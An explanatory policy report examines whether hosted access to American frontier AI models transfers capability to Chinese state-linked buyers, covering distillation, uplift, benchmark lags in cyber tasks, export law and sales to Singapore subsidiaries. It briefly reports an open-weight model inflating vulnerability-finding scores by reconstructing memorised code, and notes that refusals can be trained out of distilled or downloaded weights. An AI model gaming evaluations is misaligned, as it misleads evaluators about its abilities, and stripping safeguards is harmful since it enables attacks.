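# Does hosted access to American frontier AI models transfer capability to China?

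## What a buyer of hosted access receives, and what stays with the provider

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of the world's most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Customers in many countries pay for hosted access to them. A customer sends a question or task over the internet to a computer that the company or one of its cloud partners runs, and receives an answer but not the model itself. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips for years, and American officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether hosted access gives Chinese buyers some of the capability that Washington meant the chip rules to withhold.

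The buyers who cause most concern are state-linked, meaning state bodies, state-owned companies, and private companies that a government says work with its military or intelligence services. The Pentagon keeps a list, called the 1260H list, of what it calls Chinese military companies. A listing does not by itself make selling to the company illegal.

### How developers make a model and sell its use

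A model of this kind is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. The weights and the network's design make up the whole working model, so anyone with the weights file, the right software and enough chips can run and alter the model without asking its developer. The file can be enormous. The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters (nearly all of a model's parameters are weights), according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

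Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network and adjust the weights, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they refine the model for particular work, partly by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

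An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Most models in the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families are open-weight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody can monitor the use of such models centrally, and that copies spread quickly and irreversibly. A developer that keeps its weights private can sell access through an app such as ChatGPT, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send requests and receive answers. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API. The customer supplies examples and can then use an adjusted model, but the adjusted weights also stay on the provider's servers.

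### One request, there and back

Suppose an engineer wants help with a fault in 200 lines of code. Her software sends the code, her question and a key that identifies her account to the provider's server over an encrypted connection. The server checks the key and may also filter the text for prohibited uses. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as numbers. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. Many recent models produce long intermediate reasoning before the answer, and providers often hide that reasoning from customers. When the answer is complete, the server sends it back.

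Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the customer never sees weights, architecture or source code, only a web response containing the answer. Companies report suspicious use in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer. The engineer's employer also benefited from hardware it might be unable to buy, because the provider's chips did all the computing.

The server may not belong to the model's developer. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and the developer has no access to the logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* also says that Anthropic staff cannot reach the machines that run the model.

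How much AWS keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it stores prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and its two successors for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them. It stores nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier flags, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and some large customers can obtain an exemption from storage. AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the terms. The claim that "the provider can see what the buyer does" needs checking case by case, because sometimes only the cloud partner can see it and sometimes nobody has a record.

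### Why answers are not weights, and what they carry anyway

A buyer of hosted access receives answers calculated using the model's weights, but not the weights themselves. Many different sets of weights could have produced the same answer, and researchers have no practical way to recover a trillion or more weights from a collection of answers.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second network with quite different weights can learn. They argued that people too readily identify this knowledge with the model's particular weights. In the technique they called distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model.

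In its original form the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network will almost never mistake it for a garbage truck, but it will rate that mistake as far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot, and the difference carries information about how the network generalises. To bring out such small differences they divide every score z by a number T, the temperature, before turning scores into probabilities:

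qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In an invented example, the BMW scores 10, the garbage truck 4 and the carrot 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and the last two would have almost no effect on the student's training. At T = 5 they become 70%, 21% and 9%. The student trains on these softened probabilities, which the paper calls soft targets.

The gain from soft targets can be large. On a test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. In a speech recognition experiment, they trained a student on only 3% of the data. It classified 44.5% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets, close to the 58.9% reached with the full data.

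A buyer of hosted access cannot normally do this, because the API does not return the full probabilities. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) suggests that providers withhold them because a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every step, is bulky and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent this use. Some APIs have returned a small part of the information. According to OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* (2023), since archived, customers could request the probabilities of at most five likely tokens at each position.

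What people now call distillation is therefore something plainer. The buyer collects prompts and the teacher's written answers, and trains the student to produce those answers. *SODA* (2026) traces the standard version to work by Kim and Rush in 2016 and writes its objective as

L(θ) = −E[log q_θ(y | x)]

where x is a prompt, y the teacher's answer, and q_θ(y | x) the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to that answer. Training lowers L by making the teacher's text more probable. The student gets the word the teacher's software picked and learns nothing directly about the runners-up, the garbage trucks and carrots. Nor does anyone expect an exact copy: *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) rules that out as a sensible goal, since even the teacher's own wording varies from one run to the next.

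A student model can still learn a good deal from text alone. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a student with 14 billion parameters that scored comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on one automatic evaluation. That evaluation used another model to grade chat answers, so the result does not mean that the student would match its teacher in long programming jobs or research.

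A buyer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) counts as distillation in today's broad sense. The buyer's own hardware limits this use. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, explains that the student must generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing, and that another model's text cannot replace them. An API helps even less with pre-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation affect post-training, and therefore interim releases in the near term, while limits on rented computing power affect the large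 pre-training runs behind flagship models.

### Three routes to a foreign buyer

Capability can reach a buyer abroad through use of the model while connected, through distillation, or through the weights themselves.

| Route | What the buyer holds afterwards | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use while connected | The answers, and any work done with them | The exchanges, if it or its cloud partner keeps records | All further use | In force, though users sometimes get round them |
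| Distillation | The weights of its own student model | The exchanges, but not the training | Further exchanges, but not the student | Up to the buyer |
| Obtaining the weights | The model itself | Nothing the buyer does with its copy | Nothing, once the copy is out | The buyer can strip them out |

Providers do cut customers off. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after it suspected distillation. But providers can't always tell whom to cut off, because an API key identifies only an account, which may belong to a reseller or to someone with false identity documents. American companies say Chinese developers have run distillation campaigns through such accounts.

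The provider can close every account used for distillation, but it can't stop the buyer from running the student model on its own machines. It is unsettled whether the teacher model's refusals and other safety behaviors pass to the student along with its skills, and Sokhansanj wants a government institute to study this. The answer matters less if the buyer is determined, because it holds the student's weights and can train out any behaviors it doesn't want.

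Stolen weights would give the buyer everything the network can do, but not the filters, search tools and other software that turn a model into a product, the chips to run it, or the next version. As of December 2025, no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lawful publication has much the same effect on control, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

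### Four ways to measure what the buyer gained

Uplift is what a user achieves with a model minus what the same user achieves with the best alternative. The idea comes from risk assessment, where *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement that the risk of releasing a model's weights should count only to the extent that it exceeds the risk from what already exists. The same subtraction works for benefits to a buyer. A Chinese state-linked buyer's alternative is rarely to do without AI, since it can download Chinese open-weight models. Uplift can also shrink while the hosted model stays the same, if a better free model is released.

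Researchers measure how far one group of models lags another by finding how long ago a leading model first reached the score a trailing model gets today on the same test. The research group Epoch AI put the gap between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Other tests can give different results, and a lag in months doesn't measure how much a given buyer would notice the difference at work.

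Compute saving is the factor by which a technique cuts the computation needed to reach a given test score. If a developer needs 100 units of computing to reach a score unaided and 25 with a teacher's answers, the saving is fourfold. Anyone quoting this figure should say whether it includes the computing the provider spent on producing the answers. That computing is what attracts the buyer. Interconnects calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and Lambert thinks it is far easier for a Chinese laboratory to get into a banned API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

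Persistence is how much of the gain remains after access ends. As a fraction:

persistence = (result after the cut-off − result with the best alternative) / (result while connected − result with the best alternative)

These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. A department at a state-owned shipbuilder repairs faults in the company's design software. It fixes 40 faults a week using the best open-weight model on its own servers. It then buys hosted access to a frontier model and fixes 100 a week, an uplift of 60. After ten weeks the provider closes the account. The staff keep some useful scripts and a few new habits, so they now fix 42 a week. Persistence is 2/60, or about 3%. The compute saving is zero because the department trained no models. If open-weight models consistently trail by six months, the department should be able to fix nearly 100 faults a week again with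 a free open-weight model about six months after the hosted model's release.

The 600 extra repairs also remain, which is fairly harmless when the work is on design software. But if the department had spent the ten weeks finding weaknesses in a foreign navy's networks, it would still have the stolen files, and a persistence of 3% would be a poor guide to the damage. The products of the work must be counted separately because the fraction measures only the ability to do more of the same work.

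The fraction would change if the department had saved its exchanges and fine-tuned its open-weight model on them. If this raised its later rate to 55 faults a week, persistence would be 15/60, or 25%, under the same contract and possibly with the same prompts.

One person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly delayed GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times. If that is right, a developer that has used distillation keeps its current model but still wants new answers from the provider's model to train the next one. The claim comes from a single anonymous source, though, and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, denies that distillation accounts for the performance of its Kimi K3.

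### A revocable service, or an export in all but name

Some people see hosted access as a service that the provider can withdraw. The machine stays where it is, and the provider can monitor use, refuse requests and disconnect customers. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce safeguards and monitor for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," the company told the *Financial Times*, as The Next Web reports. The US government long leaned toward this view too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials built the rules around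 discrete transfers of an identifiable item, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Such rules are a poor fit for a model that customers can call at any hour. Refusing access can also reduce oversight, because a customer whom OpenAI turns away may download an open-weight model instead, and then no American company can see how it is used.

Others judge transfer by what the buyer can do. On this view, a military laboratory that solves a problem with the model has benefited from it, even if no file crossed a border. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in. Anthropic bars Chinese companies, and foreign entities they own, from its frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and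 treated API access to two Anthropic models as a release that needs a licence, a reading that lawyers dispute. Distillation supports the case for counting access as transfer, because it gives the buyer something it keeps after the account closes. Delays in detection support it too, because a provider can stop misuse only after noticing it, and by then the buyer has the answers.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI and Google earn money from the sales they defend, and Sokhansanj warns that poorly targeted measures against distillation would serve the AI companies' commercial interests more than the public's. Part of the disagreement is about quantities, and evidence could narrow it. Someone who thinks hosted models barely improve on free Chinese ones should worry less about a sale than someone who thinks the uplift is large, and either could be shown wrong. But a persistence of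 3% will not reassure someone who objects to an American company giving a foreign military any help at all, even for a week.

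## What Chinese state-linked buyers can already run for themselves

For most Chinese state bodies, the best alternative to hosted access is a DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM or Kimi model running in their own buildings. How much hosted access adds therefore depends on how good those models are and how well state bodies can run them.

### Domestic models in military and police records

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its tenders, which invite companies to offer a product, and some contract award notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of tenders from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. These tenders all predate R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek well known in January 2025. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting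 China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes later tenders for deploying models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and concludes that the Chinese military is actively adopting commercial language models.

The PLA favoured DeepSeek in 2025. Reuters found signs of DeepSeek use in a dozen PLA tenders from that year and a reference to Alibaba's Qwen in just one (carried by BusinessWorld). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that both the army and the police use the model, and that PLA experts want to build it in throughout command, communications, intelligence and surveillance. The PLA has not settled on this, however, as some of its powerful institutions back the model and others doubt that it is much use. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen. The defence ministry, DeepSeek and the state-owned arms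 maker Norinco did not answer its questions, according to Taipei Times (2025).

Among civilian bodies, ports and big-city governments adopted DeepSeek within two months of R1's release, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. VOA (2025) reported that TopSec and QAX, two security companies that work directly for the Chinese government, had announced they were integrating DeepSeek into their services. A third company, NetEase, expected DeepSeek to improve its censorship and surveillance.

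The PLA very likely uses both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* lists Meta, OpenAI and the research project BigScience among the probable foreign sources, and DeepSeek, Tsinghua University, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud among the Chinese ones. OpenAI's inclusion does not establish that the PLA used hosted access, because OpenAI had published the weights of some older models. Recorded Future also found PLA patent applications for systems that process satellite images and write intelligence reports.

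A tender proves that a buyer with a budget publicly sought something, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked or that officers used it. A contract notice is better evidence because it at least shows that the buyer chose a supplier. CSET (2025) used 2,857 contract notices in a separate study of Chinese military AI. A patent application is weaker evidence than either, because an institute can patent a system it never builds. These records can also understate use, because secret programmes do not publish tenders and a unit with spare chips can install DeepSeek without buying anything.

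Actual use matters less to the baseline than one might expect, because a body that has not yet downloaded these models could do so at any time. The records show that parts of the Chinese state want to run them on their own systems, and that some have sought suppliers to help.

### How far the Chinese models trail

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much a model's measured lag in months depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with proprietary models on an index from the ranking company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which was then 3.4 months old. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not measure that nine-point gap.

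Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, though Chinese companies make many of the leading open models.

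AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a narrower comparison in July 2026. It tests models on short tasks that each test one hacking skill, at four levels of difficulty, and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on the short tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on the ranges. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* includes DeepSeek V4-Pro among the models in the four-to-seven-month range. AISI warns against drawing wider conclusions from these figures, which cover only hacking.

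Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's newest evaluation covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the two institutes tested together in July 2026. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. The institutes called the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3.

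CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks earlier, rests on far more evidence. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and tested it in cyber, software, science and mathematics. It combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On the resulting scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that had solved a task half the time would solve it 10 times out of 11. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and with Opus 4.6 in cyber, a lag of four months.

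CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it lagged the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek had acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its own technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's first evaluation in the series, in September 2025, also found DeepSeek's models behind. CAISI (2025) then judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model of November 2025, but still behind the American leaders.

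Benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 give different estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese lag on LiveBench at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. By late November the Artificial Analysis index had Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, which is 28% lower. Tom's Hardware notes that a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method had widened the gap somewhat, but American companies had also released stronger models. Neither percentage can be converted into months. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, while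 people in Washington kept describing China as catching up.

### What refusing access denies

If the best downloadable Chinese model trails the best hosted American model by L months, a task that the American model can first do in month T becomes possible on the Chinese model in about month T + L. A buyer that the American companies refuse from the start waits about L months to do that task. If they instead cut the buyer off three months after T, it goes without for only about L − 3 months.

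Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so by AISI's figures, refusing a Chinese buyer delayed its access to that level of skill on short hacking tasks by about four months. For longer network attacks, the delay was seven months, from November 2025 to June 2026. So refusal delays a buyer by at most about L months on any task that both models can eventually do.

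The limit applies to each task separately. By the time the buyer can run February's abilities on its own machines, the American companies' customers have June's. If the lag stays at L months, the buyer will always need hosted access to get the latest L months of abilities. Whether that matters depends on what someone can do with those abilities.

The lag, L, may also change. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay from Epoch AI, found the lag fairly constant and predicted that it probably would not narrow much over the next two or three years, mainly because Chinese developers have far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said the gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months as limits on rented chips and on distillation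 take effect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) believes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, refusing access could lengthen the lag, which this calculation takes as given.

### Where the arithmetic fails

A partly finished exploit is useless to an attacker who needs to take over a computer. ExploitBench, a public test, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and awards points for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. In the joint test, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the points but never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, at which the attacker can run any program on the target. It failed to reach that stage in all 41 attempts, while the strongest American models reached it in 20 of the 41 on average.

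Long tasks magnify small differences in the same way. In a 32-step attack with no second tries, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% a step, it finishes about 72% of the time. Real attacks allow second tries, but the results on the simulated company network had a similar spread. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all three models would probably succeed less often against a defended network.

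Chinese models soon crossed the exploit threshold. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic tested it on the same 41 flaws, ten times each. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of the 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its numbers are not directly comparable with the institutes', but they suggest that Chinese models went from no exploits to near parity with an April model in about the time expected from the lag. Four months can still be decisive for time-limited tasks. If a defender finds and repairs a flaw in April, an attacker whose model could have found it in August is too late.

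The lag also differs from one kind of work to another. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, against four months on its general index. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models on public sale spread much more widely:

| Task (percentage score) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
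|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Repairing faults in public code | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Moving a program into another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building browser exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Hosted access gives a buyer almost no extra help with textbook science, but it might help a great deal with converting a large body of old software. On some work, the American models have no lead. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and had seven models, none of them from Anthropic, look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 averaged 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

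Some of the high scores overstate what the models can do. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test. On the program-conversion test in the table, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6, although Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Scores can also be inflated when a model has memorized the code it is tested on. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Its training data evidently included many of the original programs. Closed models do this too, but memorized code would not help a model find flaws in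 a navy's private software, which no AI developer has seen.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would widen Epoch's four-month gap to nearly eight months. It is a rough correction, because people running private benchmarks often rent open models from third parties, and a badly configured copy would score too low and make the gap look too large.

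These measurements also apply only if the buyer has the chips to run the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300, advanced American chips of the kind Washington has tried to keep from China. The next generation may need more of them. GLM-5.5 is planned to have roughly 3 trillion parameters, which would take up about 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so it would take at least 22 of them just to store one copy. Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei's chips, and Probasco and her colleagues found the PLA also looking for American-designed ones. Local governments are in a worse position. The Jamestown Foundation describes shortages of computing power and energy in many parts of the country as a bottleneck for their AI services.

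A buyer short of chips would gain from hosted access even if the lag, L, were zero, because the model runs on the provider's machines. The buyer could also use a new model on the day of its release. A unit that relies on its own servers may have to run a tender first, and its total wait is L plus the installation time.

### Why secret work favours a weaker model

To get help with a fault in a radar system, an engineer has to give the model the radar's code. If the model is hosted in America, the code goes to an American company's servers. Encryption protects the code in transit but not from the provider, whose model must read it. Cloud partners such as AWS also keep some requests for a time, and an American court can order a company to hand over what it keeps. Even harmless-looking requests can reveal what a unit is working on, and when. A reseller or a false name hides who is asking, but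 the provider can still read the code, and a reseller might see it too.

An open-weight model on a closed network avoids all this. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes the same point about ordinary companies, which can use a local model on code, logs and vulnerability reports that cannot easily leave internal systems. However, the organisation then has to handle access, monitoring and security itself.

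Secrecy therefore reduces the uplift from hosted access, but doesn't remove it for buyers who also have work that isn't secret. The state-owned shipbuilder in the earlier example fixed 40 faults a week with a local model and 100 with a hosted one. If its staff spend a third of their time on secret naval software and use only the local model for that, they would fix 80 faults a week (two thirds of 100 plus one third of 40), and the uplift would fall from 60 to 40. A design bureau whose work is all secret would gain nothing from hosted access, however strong the model.

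Attackers have another reason to run Chinese models themselves. CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards before testing their hacking skills, so its scores reflect more capability than a paying customer normally gets. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tests of exploit development, and anyone who has its weights can remove the remaining refusals. For a hacking unit, the practical gap between a filtered frontier model and an unfiltered Chinese one may be much smaller than the gap in CAISI's scores.

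None of this stops a Chinese developer from collecting answers for distillation. Competition mathematics and practice programming problems contain no state secrets, so a company that wants training data can send millions of them to an American model.

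## Sales by OpenAI and Google to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three Chinese companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list. Both sellers confirmed the sales, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. The sales were legal, and OpenAI and Google knew who their customers were.

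Alibaba is best known for online shopping, Tencent for the messaging app WeChat and Baidu for its search engine, but all three also run cloud businesses and develop AI models. A typical buyer, such as a shipbuilder, would mostly use a hosted model's answers in its own business, but Alibaba could also train its Qwen models on them if it ignored the seller's terms.

As far as the press reports show, neither seller disclosed which models the subsidiaries bought, when the sales began, how many exchanges they covered or what the buyers did with the answers, so it is unknown how much capability the subsidiaries gained. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, American restrictions at the time blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the subsidiaries probably had access to somewhat weaker models. If they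 had GPT-5.5, CAISI's scores suggest a large gain over GLM-5.2 in converting programs and almost none in school mathematics.

The subsidiaries may have had ordinary reasons to buy. Chinese technology companies use data centres in Southeast Asia to serve customers abroad, and Alibaba wants a larger share of the world cloud market, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Ang's *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also opened applied AI laboratories in Singapore within about a year. A Singapore office that writes software for Thai shoppers would have much the same use for GPT-5.5 whoever owned the office.

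### Why the sales were lawful

American export controls apply to named organisations and particular places, and Singapore is not a restricted place. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* adds that a subsidiary incorporated there can sign contracts that its mainland parent cannot. But much of the barrier to the parents buying was OpenAI's own refusal to serve mainland China. American law had no general ban on selling AI software to Chinese companies, even those on the 1260H list.

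The list takes its name from section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021, which requires the Pentagon to identify "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The law's wide definition covers companies that the PLA owns or controls, but also "military-civil fusion contributors". A company can qualify as one through research projects with China's industry ministry. The number of listed companies has grown to 188, from 20 under an earlier law, according to Fortune (2026).

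Since June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with companies it lists as linked to the Chinese military, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties, according to NDTV's *Alibaba Sues US For Being Linked To Chinese Military*. A listed company can also lose research funding, and investors treat listing as a warning. These rules apply to the Pentagon's purchases, so they do not restrict what Alibaba buys from OpenAI.

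The Entity List, which BIS runs, is the one that restricts sales. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025. Adding Alibaba might not have stopped the Singapore sales, because the licence requirement applies to exports and similar transfers, and BIS had long held that remote use of cloud software is neither. To end such sales, lawmakers would have to decide which companies to name and also either change what counts as an export or ban the service directly.

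### Alibaba's case against the Pentagon

Whether these companies count as state-linked rests on the Pentagon's judgement, which Alibaba disputes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress in a letter of 7 October 2025 that Alibaba and Baidu should be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. About three weeks later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. A version of the list naming both companies appeared briefly in February 2026, and the Pentagon formally added them on 8 June. Tencent had been on the list since 2025 and has also sought removal. The eight months between Feinberg's letter and the formal listing suggest that diplomacy may affect which companies are on the list at a given time, so a listing date is a poor guide to when a company's ties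 to the army began.

Alibaba sued in a federal court in San Jose on 23 June, calling its designation "arbitrary and capricious" and denying any military ties. Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* quotes the complaint, in which Alibaba argues that no member of its board has a military affiliation and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing. Even if all of this is true, Alibaba could still meet the law's wide definition. A cloud service built for retailers can also host an army's software. But a company that meets the definition through a research project with a ministry may never have served the PLA.

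The court has so far ruled only on a lobbying ban tied to the Pentagon's blacklist of Chinese companies. A new law barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a Chinese company on the list, so Washington lobbying firms dropped their Chinese clients to keep their defence ones. Alibaba argued that the law violated its rights to free speech and due process, and Judge Eumi K. Lee temporarily protected it from the ban in early July (Dent, 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*). On 26 October the company won a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* notes that the judge did not rule on the listing itself. Alibaba is still on the list, and the Pentagon's reasons for putting it there have not yet been tested in court.

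### The same customer under three sets of rules

Anthropic would have refused all three subsidiaries. Since September 2025 it has barred any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another country it does not serve. A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Shenzhen firm cannot use Claude. If the firm owns 40%, the company passes the ownership test, but Anthropic can still refuse it if the firm controls it in some other way.

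Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that moving the office abroad does not remove that pressure. Anthropic also feared that subsidiaries would distil its models. It expected the restrictions to cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. OpenAI and Google have not said what their sales to Chinese-owned companies are worth, so Anthropic's figure is the best available hint of how large such business can be, though it covers many more customers than Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

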